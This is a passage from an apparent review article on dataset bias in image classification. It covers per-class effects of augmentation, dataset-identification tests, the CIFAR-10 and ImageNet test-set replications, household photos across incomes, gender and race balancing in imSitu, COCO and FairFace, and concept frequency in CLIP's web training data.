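Unlike re-weighting, augmentation and masked pretraining raised accuracy on the hard third on ImageNet without lowering it on the easy third. Their gains cannot simply be added, because both comparisons end with identical scores, apparently from the same final network. But on CIFAR-100, AutoAugment and Mixup lowered accuracy on the easy third.

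Hard classes gained more partly because they started with more errors. Before the three augmentations, ViT-B misclassified 6.0% of images in the easy third of ImageNet classes and 35.8% in the hard third. Augmentation removed a larger share of the errors on easy classes (about 23%) than on hard classes (about 13%), but the gap in percentage points still narrowed. On CIFAR-100, class-specific margins removed a slightly larger share of errors in the hard third (12%) than in the easy third (9%).

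These gains are compatible with the harm from cropping, because average accuracy over a third of ImageNet's classes can rise while some of those classes get worse. When Kirichenko and colleagues lowered the minimum crop size from 60% to 8%, overall accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but 50 classes lost 5.2 points on average. The starting points also differ, because Cui and colleagues added the other augmentations to random cropping when training their CIFAR-100 networks.

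Mixup can both narrow and widen the gaps. On the hard third of CIFAR-100, it raised average accuracy, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that it can also increase confusion between related classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) studies this problem in methods that combine images and proposes a way to search for augmentations with less class bias. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies across classes and reports that a modified training method reduces this effect.

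Developers can check for such losses before releasing a model. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing the two networks' false positives and false negatives for each class.

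## Tests of how well balanced datasets represent other images

A class can have as many images as every other class and still show an unrepresentative selection of the things it is named after. CIFAR-10's photographs came from web searches, and Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, traced each one to its search term. By their counts, about 35% of the bird pictures came from searches for flightless birds such as ostriches, emus and cassowaries, and about 17% of the airplane pictures from searches for stealth bombers and stealth fighters.

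Few people see birds or aircraft in these proportions, which is evidence against the claim that the datasets are representative. The proportions don't show how much the mismatch affects a model. Researchers have studied that by trying to tell datasets apart, by training models on one dataset and testing them on another, and by rebuilding the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Guessing which dataset an image came from

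*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) introduced a test called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier tries to identify which dataset an image came from. If the datasets were all fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could only guess. Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, including ImageNet and Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR was drawn. It correctly identified the source of 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

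Part of this is unsurprising, because some of the datasets were meant to show whole streets and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test with cars cut out of the pictures in five datasets. The classifier still identified the correct dataset for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% by chance. The most recognisable ImageNet cars were racing cars, while those from another dataset, Caltech-101, were mostly shown from the side.

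*A Decade’s Battle on Dataset Bias*, by Liu and He, repeats the test with modern networks and much larger collections. Three of these are YFCC (100 million Flickr images), CC (12 million captioned web images) and DataComp (a billion captioned web images). After training on a million images from each, a network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Accuracy rose to 92.7% when ImageNet replaced DataComp.

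ImageNet seems to be easier to identify than most other web image collections. A network that had to tell which of five collections an image came from was right 67.4% of the time. Adding ImageNet as a sixth option raised its accuracy to 69.2%, although an extra option would normally make the task harder. Liu and He list ImageNet at 14 million images, which is the size of the full collection from which the nearly balanced ImageNet-1K was drawn, so these results apply more to that collection than to the benchmark.

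As a check, they drew three sets at random from a single source, YFCC, and trained a network to tell them apart. It scored about 33% on new images, no better than guessing.

### Image size or image content

Twenty machine-learning researchers tried to tell whether images came from YFCC, CC or DataComp and averaged 45.4% accuracy, while a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, took this as a sign that networks use something other than what the pictures show. The datasets contain images of different sizes, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves faint traces that depend on the original size.

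To test this, they gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size that is common in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. In another experiment, they shrank every photograph to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual size, which blurs the traces. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

They also trained networks only on the difference between each photograph and a copy they had shrunk and enlarged again. These networks scored 88% to 89%, higher than networks trained on the photographs themselves. The difference images also keep the outlines of objects, so this result is weaker evidence about image size than it appears.

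Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure content alone. They used DINOv2, the network trained on unlabeled images, to turn each picture into features. A standard algorithm sorted the features into three clusters without using dataset labels, and the researchers matched each cluster to a dataset in the way that gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy was 47.0%, which they call near chance. The same procedure with ten clusters recovered CIFAR-10's classes with 81.8% accuracy, so it can detect strong differences in content.

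However, clustering can miss real differences between datasets, because it groups pictures by whatever varies most. Suppose one collection shows kitchens, gardens and shops in the United States and another shows the same kinds of places in India. The pictures would probably cluster by kind of place rather than country, so the score would be close to chance even though the collections differ systematically.

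Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a linear classifier on the same DINOv2 features to predict which dataset each image came from, and it scored 66.9%. Some of that accuracy may still come from image size, since a linear classifier could also tell DataComp images from artificially enlarged versions with the same content, scoring 76.6% where chance is 50%.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) replaced each picture with a caption written by a model, then trained a language model to name the dataset from the caption alone. Its accuracy was 63.8% with one-sentence captions and 66.1% with longer ones. Image size can affect a caption only indirectly, for example if the captioning model describes small pictures more vaguely, so most of this accuracy probably reflects the pictures' content.

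| What the guess is based on | Results from | Accuracy on YFCC, CC and DataComp |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Liu and He | 84.7% |
| Photographs shrunk and enlarged | Saleknia and Sabokrou | 68% to 72% |
| DINOv2 features, linear classifier | Saleknia and Sabokrou | 66.9% |
| Captions | Zeng and colleagues | 63.8% to 66.1% |
| Average colour of the picture | Zeng and colleagues | 48.5% |
| DINOv2 features, clusters | Saleknia and Sabokrou | 47.0% |
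| Photographs, judged by people | Liu and He | 45.4% |
| Chance | | 33.3% |

Even the clusters reflect some differences in content. Among the pictures that clustering matched to the right dataset, those from CC mostly show people and indoor scenes, those from DataComp mostly show products and graphics, and those from YFCC mostly show landscapes and streets.

Saleknia and Sabokrou did not include ImageNet in their comparison, so their result does not directly challenge the 92.7%. The same kind of trace may well inflate that figure, though. According to Recht and colleagues, most ImageNet pictures measure about 500 by 400 pixels, which could help a network recognise them.

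If a classifier can tell two datasets apart, this therefore shows only that they differ systematically in some way. Its accuracy does not show how much of the difference is in the content of the images, or whether the difference would harm a model that recognises objects.

### Moving a model from one dataset to another

Torralba and Efros measured dataset bias by training classifiers on each of six datasets to find pictures with cars. Every training set had 500 pictures with a car and 2,000 without. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a model ranks the pictures with cars above the others. The mean score was 53.4% when training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4% on ImageNet pictures and an average of 34.4% on the other datasets. Class counts cannot explain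 these drops, since they were the same in every training set.

Such comparisons reflect both the bias of the datasets and how difficult each one is. When the task was to find people, the classifier trained on ImageNet did better on the other datasets (33.9%) than on ImageNet itself (20.7%), because two of the others were very easy. The methods also predate modern neural networks.

Liu and He ran a modern version of this test, training networks on each dataset by contrastive learning, without labels. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six datasets had the lowest average loss across them, even though the total number of training images was the same.

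*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) compares ImageNet with a new version called LAIONet. The researchers built LAIONet by searching the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images, for ImageNet's categories. Models trained on ImageNet were less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. Images within a class vary more in LAIONet, and the models had lower recall on classes with more varied images.

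The researchers attribute this to how each dataset's makers chose the pictures. ImageNet's annotators looked at each picture before accepting it, which can favour pictures that look typical of the class. LAIONet's makers chose pictures by their captions alone, so appearance had less influence. Some of the lost accuracy could also come from captions that mention an object the picture does not show.

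### Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

LAIONet differs from ImageNet in source and selection method, whereas Recht and colleagues tried to change as little as possible when they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they returned to the original source, Tiny Images, and collected 2,000 new pictures with nearly the same mix of search terms, so the new set has about the same share of, for example, ostriches and stealth bombers. One researcher chose the pictures using the original instructions, and another checked them. For ImageNet, they downloaded pictures from Flickr, mostly uploaded in the year after the original collection ended. Crowd workers identified the pictures that showed the right object, which gave a test set of 10,000 pictures, ten for each class.

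Every model they tested did worse on the new pictures:

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |

The new CIFAR-10 set was not quite balanced, because only 8% of its pictures showed ships, so Recht and colleagues made another version with exactly 200 pictures in each class. The best model still scored 95.5%, so its drop of 2.9 points did not change. Weaker models gained about 0.3 points, a small part of their drops. The imbalance was slight, so correcting it could not have made much difference. But the result confirms that accuracy can fall by several points between two test sets with equal class counts and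 nearly the same source.

Newer models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If developers had tuned their models to the old test sets over many years, the newest models should have lost the most. On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one. For example, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that adding Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, improved one network by 0.12 points on the old pictures and by about 1.5 on the new ones.

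Recht and colleagues ruled out several other causes on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the old test pictures were near-copies of training pictures, but removing them would lower a typical score by only 0.6 points. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures that models found hardest in each set, and on average they were no less accurate on the new pictures.

They also ran their own version of "Name That Dataset", training networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test pictures from new ones. The best network scored 53.1%, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. It had only 3,200 training pictures, so a larger experiment might have detected a difference. Models still lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new pictures, so a classifier's failure to tell two datasets apart does not prove that a model will work equally well on both.

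### How the choice of pictures changes the score

For ImageNet, the drop in accuracy depends heavily on how easily people recognise the chosen pictures. Recht and colleagues measured each picture's selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who selected it as an example of its class. They then built three test sets with ten pictures per class from the same pool of Flickr pictures, and removed incorrect labels by hand.

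| How they chose the ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies in the original ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| From those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The three sets have the same class counts and the same source, yet average accuracy varies between them by about 14 points. This variation is more useful than the drop itself for judging whether balanced datasets represent other images, because it shows how much accuracy can depend on a choice that class balance does not control.

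*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the new test set was not properly matched to the original. Recht and colleagues estimated each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who say it shows its class, from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. Suppose a Flickr picture and an original ImageNet picture both have a measured frequency of 0.75. Most Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, so the Flickr picture's true frequency is probably lower than 0.75. The ImageNet picture has already passed one round of selection, so its true frequency is probably higher. Matching pictures on measured frequency therefore makes the new test set harder than intended.

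A simplified model gives an idea of the size of this effect. With n workers per picture, a share

n / (n + α + β)

of the new pictures follows ImageNet's distribution of true frequencies, and the rest follows that of the unselected Flickr pictures. The constants α and β describe how the Flickr frequencies are spread. If both are 2, as in one of Engstrom and colleagues' illustrations, the share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40.

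Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per picture. The average was 85.2% for the original ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for the ones meant to match them. After correcting for this difference and for the remaining noise, they estimate that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remain unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

This correction greatly weakens the ImageNet result as evidence that models fail on equally clear new pictures. It does not show that ImageNet represents other images well, because the other 8 points of the drop are explained by the new pictures being harder to recognise, and users' photographs may be harder still. The correction applies only to ImageNet. Two researchers chose the CIFAR-10 pictures by hand without measuring selection frequencies, so the drop there needs a separate explanation.

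### Household photographs from richer and poorer homes

The rebuilt test sets came from the same websites as the originals, so testing on them cannot show what all of those websites leave out. One such gap is geographic, given the earlier finding that 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States. This gap affects even pictures without people, so it is a separate problem from whether ImageNet-trained models treat people differently by gender or race.

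In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries and colleagues tested publicly available recognition systems on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world, labeled with each household's income. The systems did worse on objects from poorer homes. Some objects in those homes, such as dish soap, looked different, and others appeared in unfamiliar surroundings, such as toothbrushes outside bathrooms. The study did not vary the systems' training data, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from the countries represented in that data.

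Part of this gap depends on which labels count as correct. Dollar Street files a photograph of a straw mat under "bed" if the household sleeps on it. If a model labels it "mat", it has recognised the object but fails the test. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds two labels to each picture, the object's usual name ("straw mat") and its function ("object used for sleeping"). In a check with 21 people from seven countries, agreement between the pictures and the descriptions of function was above 85% in every country. Better labels would make the scoring fairer, but a model would still have to learn what a straw mat is. A training set could contain a thousand pictures of beds, as many as of any other object, and still include no straw mats.

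More recent models have not clearly closed the gap. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well a model will work on unfamiliar data, compares many models on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. Models that scored higher on ImageNet also tended to score higher on these photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so progress on ImageNet carries over to household objects in general. But the models the method rated best gained more percentage points on photographs from richer homes than on those from poorer ones.

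This comparison covers households with incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month. *Culture Affordance Atlas* reports that incomes in the full collection range from about $27 to $19,671 after adjustment for local prices, so the result offers little evidence about the poorest homes.

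## Groups and rare subtypes inside balanced classes

Even when every class has the same number of images, each class can have a long tail of rare poses, settings, subtypes or groups of people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* gives examples from the full ImageNet, where the pictures of "mother" mainly show women holding children and those of "beekeeper" mainly show people with bees. Search engines seldom return pictures of mothers without their children.

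### Common and rare pictures within a class

Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, compared accuracy on common and rare kinds of image within the same class. They trained on 114 images from each ImageNet-1K class. ImageNet has no labels for pose or setting, so they used a pretrained network's features to group each class's images into six clusters, then tested on ten images from each cluster. Accuracy was 57.0% on the two largest clusters of each class, 40.1% on the middle two and 28.1% on the two smallest.

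They explain the gap with a longer version of Bayes' rule. It splits an image into core features, which every member of the class has, and attributes, which vary:

P(class | image) = [P(core | class) / P(core)] × [P(attributes | class, core) / P(attributes | core)] × P(class)

Equal counts make the last factor, the class prior, the same for every class, but they don't remove the middle factor. Suppose 90% of the doves in a training set are white and 10% are brown, while feathered animals as a whole are half white and half brown. The middle factor is then 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for a white dove and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for a brown one. If the other factors are equal, the probability of "dove" is therefore one-ninth as high for the brown dove as for the white one. The same factor can tie a class to its usual background. If most tractors in the training set stand in fields, the model may label a harvester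 in a field "tractor".

Methods that correct for unequal class counts do not help here. On the smallest clusters, retraining the classifier and balanced softmax both gave 27.6% accuracy, slightly below the 28.1% reached without correction. Tang and colleagues instead build a second version of the training set, in which the 20% of each class's images that the network is least confident about make up 80% of the class. They then train the network to keep each class's features close to the same average in both versions. Together with random augmentation, this raised accuracy on the smallest clusters to 37.5%. Accuracy on the largest clusters also rose, to 67.4%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points.

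Rarity may not fully explain the gap. Small clusters could also contain more of the cluttered or mislabelled pictures, which would be hard to classify even if they were common. Tang and colleagues balanced the clusters only in the test set, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Pukowski and Osmani trace this idea, which is older than modern neural networks, to Holte and colleagues, who observed that a class can consist of several clusters of different sizes, called disjuncts, and that the small ones are harder to learn. Jo and Japkowicz later argued that unequal class counts do harm mainly because they create small disjuncts. If they are right, adding pictures to a rare class helps only when some of them show its rare subtypes. Pukowski and Osmani note that there is little research on imbalance within classes and that its importance is still an open question.

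### What networks lose without their rare examples

Removing rare images from the training set tests more directly whether they matter. Feldman and Zhang (2020) did this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* to test a theory about why networks memorise. According to this theory, a rare subtype may have only one example in the training set, and the network has to learn the label from that example alone to recognise similar pictures later. It cannot distinguish such an example from a mislabelled picture, so it memorises both.

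They define the memorisation of a training image as

P(correct on the image | trained with it) − P(correct on the image | trained without it)

The influence of a training image on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image. Leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs on a dataset the size of CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. Each CIFAR-100 image was therefore in the training data of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200, so comparing the two sets gives an estimate for every image at once.

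On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them from training lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest, but the memorised images include outliers and labelling mistakes, which could probably be removed without harming accuracy.

Feldman and Zhang also searched CIFAR-100 for pairs of same-class images in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. Of these test images, 774 depended this strongly on only one training image. When they retrained networks without the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the dataset, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%,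 which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

This is good evidence that single unusual images matter in a dataset with exactly equal class counts, but not all of these images represent rare subtypes. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-copies or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

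In another test, Feldman and Zhang kept the features of a fully trained CIFAR-100 network fixed and trained only new linear classifiers on the random subsets. Just 38 training images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. Most memorisation therefore happens in the features, which helps explain why adjusting the classifier does so little for rare clusters.

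Feldman and Zhang infer that methods which limit memorisation, such as differential privacy, will reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups. But Berrada and colleagues found that differential privacy did not widen the gaps between groups of patients in their chest X-ray experiments, which suggests that this does not always happen.

### People in ImageNet and in its models' features

ImageNet-1K has only three classes of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and ballplayers. The full ImageNet has 2,832, which contain about 8% of its images. For *Towards Fairer Datasets*, twelve graduate students reviewed the names of these categories and marked 1,593 as offensive or sensitive. Crowd workers then rated how easily each of the other 1,239 brings a picture to mind. Only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5, and the researchers recommend training recognition models on only those people categories.

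They checked who appears in 100 random images from each of the 139 remaining categories that had at least 100 images. This sample was class-balanced, yet on average only 6.2% of the skin-colour labels in a category were "dark". The categories with many dark-skinned people matched stereotypes, such as "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). Women were also under-represented overall. The workers judged gender, skin colour and age by appearance, so the figures describe how people look in the photographs, not how they identify.

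People also appear in ImageNet-1K's pictures of pets, household objects and sports. According to the same paper, Dulhanty and Wong estimated that males aged 15 to 29 are the largest group of people in ImageNet-1K. They used computer models to guess age and gender, and those models may be biased.

Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, looked for traces of such groups inside three networks trained on ImageNet. They ran faces from 126 groups, defined by combinations of race, age and gender, through the networks and trained linear classifiers to identify each face's group from the features in different layers. In the middle layers of two networks, the classifiers were very accurate on their training faces, but accuracy on new faces was low for all three networks.

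Krug and Stober also compared the average features of the groups, which differed more by age than by race or gender in all three networks. They treat any such difference as a sign of bias, but a network that recognises textures and shapes would probably respond to wrinkles whatever its training set contained. They did not compare networks trained on other datasets, so their results do not show that the make-up of ImageNet is responsible. They also did not test whether the differences lead to worse decisions about any group.

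### Equal numbers of men and women for every label

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of balancing by group. It used photographs that include people from two collections: imSitu, which labels each picture with an action such as cooking, and COCO, which labels 80 kinds of everyday object. In imSitu, women appear cooking twice as often as men, but an earlier model trained on it predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. Wang and colleagues tested whether balancing the data would stop a model from exaggerating such patterns.

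They use three measures:

- Dataset leakage is how often a classifier can guess a person's gender from the correct labels alone, such as "cooking" or "handbag". They test it on equal numbers of men and women, so guessing at random gives 50%.
- Model leakage is how often a classifier can guess gender from the outputs of a model that recognises actions or objects.
- Bias amplification is model leakage minus the dataset leakage that remains after random changes have made the correct labels as inaccurate as the model's answers.

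In symbols, amplification is

Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

where λ_M is model leakage, λ_D is dataset leakage and a is the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues measure accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The random changes matter because a model that makes many mistakes should reveal less about gender than the correct labels do, as long as its mistakes have nothing to do with gender.

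They then removed pictures to make men and women appear equally often with every label. This is simple in imSitu, where each picture has one action. COCO pictures can contain several objects, so the balance there was only approximate, with a ratio between the two genders of at most 1.08 for any object.

| Training set | Men | Women | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Dataset leakage at the model's F1 | Amplification (points) | F1 |
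|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 14,199 | 10,102 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 | 7,342 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| COCO, original | 16,225 | 6,601 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 | 3,078 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 | 42.9 |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but amplification did not fall on either imSitu or COCO. On imSitu, the model's outputs revealed almost as much about gender as before. On COCO, model leakage fell by about seven points, roughly a third of its distance above chance, but amplification stayed the same because the leakage expected from the labels fell by a similar amount.

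Wang and colleagues suggest that the models pick up unlabelled details. For example, a dataset might show equal numbers of men and women cooking, with children present in many of the cooking pictures. A model could then learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will predict "cooking" for women too often. Balancing the dataset for children as well would require labelling them first.

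The experiment has two weaknesses. First, balancing cut the training set by 40% for imSitu and by 73% for COCO, and the models became much less accurate. A fairer comparison would include an unbalanced training set of the same reduced size. Second, the classifier that guesses gender receives the correct labels as yes-or-no answers but the model's outputs as numerical scores, which carry more information. Part of the measured amplification may come from this difference in format.

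Wang and colleagues had more success when they changed the training method, using an approach called adversarial debiasing. They added a second network that predicts gender from the main model's features, and trained the main model both to do its task and to make those predictions less accurate. Without any balancing, this reduced amplification from 20.5 to 6.6 points on imSitu and from 9.9 to 4.6 on COCO. F1 fell by 2.3 and 1.2 points, compared with 6.2 and 10.9 points for balancing. Using both methods on COCO reduced model leakage to 54.9%, close to chance, but F1 fell to 39.0.

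### Clues to gender outside the person

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested how many such clues there are. They hid parts of the pictures in COCO and OpenImages, another large collection, and trained classifiers to predict the gender that annotators had recorded. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random picture labelled "female" above a random one labelled "male". A score of 50% means the classifier does no better than guessing.

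| What the classifier can use | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% | 81.2% |
| Which labelled objects are present | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| The picture with a box covering the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| Only the size, shape and position of that box | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| Only the average colour of the picture | 58.0% | 59.1% |

Average colour probably helps a model tell pictures of men from pictures of women because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups. In COCO, women fill 18% of the picture on average and men fill 13%. Meister and colleagues repeated the tests that hide people or backgrounds on data with equal numbers of men and women and got similar results, so equal numbers do not make the pictures alike in other respects.

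This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation by showing that many unlabelled details carry information about gender. It does not show that a model trained to recognise objects uses all of them. Meister and colleagues state that such a clue need not worsen performance for either group.

They also question attempts to remove the clues. In a version of adversarial debiasing that blanks out parts of the picture itself, they found that 76.8% of the removed pixels were in the background, where they may help with recognising objects. Most of a typical picture is background, however, and if people fill 13% to 18% of the picture, the method removed a larger share of the person than of the background. It still blanked out about a fifth of the background, which is a real drawback for a model that has to find a frisbee or a bench.

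### Face datasets with balanced groups

Balancing by group has worked better for face datasets, where researchers can add pictures of under-represented people instead of discarding pictures of others. The FairFace dataset has 108,501 faces in seven racial groups of similar size. *FairFace* trained the same kind of network on each of four datasets, this one and three older ones, to classify faces as male or female. It then tested the networks on faces from outside the training datasets, taken from tweets, news photographs and pictures of protests.

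| Training set | Faces | Women | Men | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 | 95.0% | 95.9% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| FairFace, reduced | 9,000 | 92.1% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| UTKFace | 20,000 | 84.3% | 93.1% | 91.0% | 88.7% |
| LFWA+ | 13,000 | 62.0% | 94.3% | 85.0% | 81.5% |
| CelebA | 200,000 | 94.7% | 82.9% | 88.4% | 85.3% |

The differences were even larger for combinations of race and gender. The network trained on LFWA+ correctly classified only 43.2% of Black women, while the lowest score for the network trained on FairFace was 87.3%, for East Asian men. Dataset size is not the main reason, because the reduced version of FairFace has fewer faces than any of the older datasets and still gave smaller gaps.

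Racial balance may not be the whole reason either. The paper lists UTKFace as balanced by race too, and reports that most face datasets are between 40% and 60% male. Yet the network trained on UTKFace was almost nine points less accurate on women than on men. FairFace's pictures also come mainly from ordinary Flickr photographs, while many older datasets rely on celebrities, and this greater variety probably helped.

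A network trained on FairFace, which is balanced by race, correctly identified the race of 92.8% of white faces but only 24.7% of Latino faces. Unequal class counts cannot explain this gap either. The racial categories are part of the problem, because crowd workers assigned them by appearance and some of the groups look alike.

In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) combined FairFace, UTKFace and other collections into BalancedFace, which aims for equal shares of 189 combinations of age, race and gender. A network correctly classified 55.0% of Black women as female when trained on UTKFace, 65.0% when trained on FairFace and 72.1% when trained on BalancedFace. Among women, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups fell from 19.5 percentage points with FairFace to 8.9 with BalancedFace.

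Some of this narrowing came from lower scores for groups that had done well. The score for East Asian women fell from 84.5% to 81.0%, and overall accuracy was slightly lower than with the other datasets. Bahiru and colleagues also tested each network on a held-out part of its own dataset, so both the training faces and the test faces differed between networks. The *FairFace* tests are stronger evidence that a better mix of people narrows the gaps, because they used the same outside pictures for every network.

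### Balancing several traits at once

Each extra trait used to divide a dataset multiplies the number of groups that need enough pictures. FairFace has a similar number of pictures for each race, but when Krug and Stober divided its training set by race, age and gender together, the groups ranged from 22 pictures of Middle Eastern women over 70 to 2,972 of white women in their twenties.

Removing images to balance a category quickly becomes wasteful. *Towards Fairer Datasets* proposes a tool that balances an ImageNet category by one trait at a time, because balancing several would leave too few images. For example, if 62 of a category's 1,000 photographs show people with dark skin, keeping equal numbers of people with light, medium and dark skin would leave at most 186. If only 20 of those 62 show women, balancing gender within each skin colour as well would leave 120.

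Discarding pictures to balance the classes can hurt a model more than the balance helps it. Tang and colleagues trained one network on 144,000 objects cropped from COCO pictures, over 40% of them people, and another on a class-balanced set of 32,000. They tested each network on a set of objects selected to be balanced by class and more even in their attributes. The network trained on the larger, unbalanced set scored 63.8% and the other 50.2%, although the two test sets differed in size.

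## Models trained on long-tailed web data

Many current image models learn from long-tailed collections of captioned web pictures, but developers usually report their accuracy on ImageNet's balanced validation set. A good score there can hide poor performance on rare things. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) compares CLIP models of the same size trained on different collections. The model trained on DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion web images, scored 69.2% on ImageNet but only 16.7% on an iNaturalist test with 1,010 species. The model trained on EntityNet, about 33 million images that the researchers gathered by searching for named entities, scored 61.5% on ImageNet and 38.3% on the iNaturalist test.

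EntityNet's choice of concepts also hurt its model on the 590 ImageNet classes that are not living things, where it was 11 points behind. The effect of a concept's frequency alone is harder to measure, because web collections have no class labels to count.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. During training, the model receives a batch of pictures with their captions and has to match each picture to its own caption and each caption to its own picture. For a picture with the list v and captions with the lists t_1 to t_n, the probability of caption k is

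P(caption k | picture) = e^(v · t_k / T) / Σ e^(v · t_i / T)

Here v · t_k is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and T is a constant that the model learns. The formula is an ordinary softmax with captions in place of classes.

Researchers classify a picture by putting each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a goldfish" and choosing the sentence to which the model assigns the highest probability. They call this zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on the benchmark's images. The list of classes can change without retraining, so there is no fixed image count per class for calculating a class prior.

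CLIP's training loss already includes a kind of balancing, according to *The Benefits of Balance* (2024). The loss scales the matching scores in a batch so that they add up to one for each picture and, separately, for each caption. This gives individual pictures and captions equal weight but doesn't balance concepts, so a hundred captions about dogs still count a hundred times.

### Estimating how often a concept appears

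Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, estimate a concept's frequency from captions in two steps:

1. They ask ChatGPT for synonyms of the concept and find all captions that contain one of them. For "tiger", this includes "Panthera tigris".
2. They ask another language model, Llama 2, whether each caption refers to the right thing. This removes captions about tiger sharks and Tiger Woods.

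The researchers adjusted the definitions given to Llama 2 until more than 85% of the captions it kept for each concept were correct in a small hand-checked sample. They could not measure how many relevant captions the method misses. The method also misses anything a picture shows but its caption doesn't mention.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) searches both captions and pictures for each concept, using a model to tag what the pictures show. It counts a picture-caption pair only if the concept appears in both. The picture and caption shared none of the studied concepts in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr pictures.

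Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appeared in web collections. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. The collections had similar tails, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between their concept frequencies, although their makers gathered and filtered them differently.

### Evidence that rare concepts have lower accuracy

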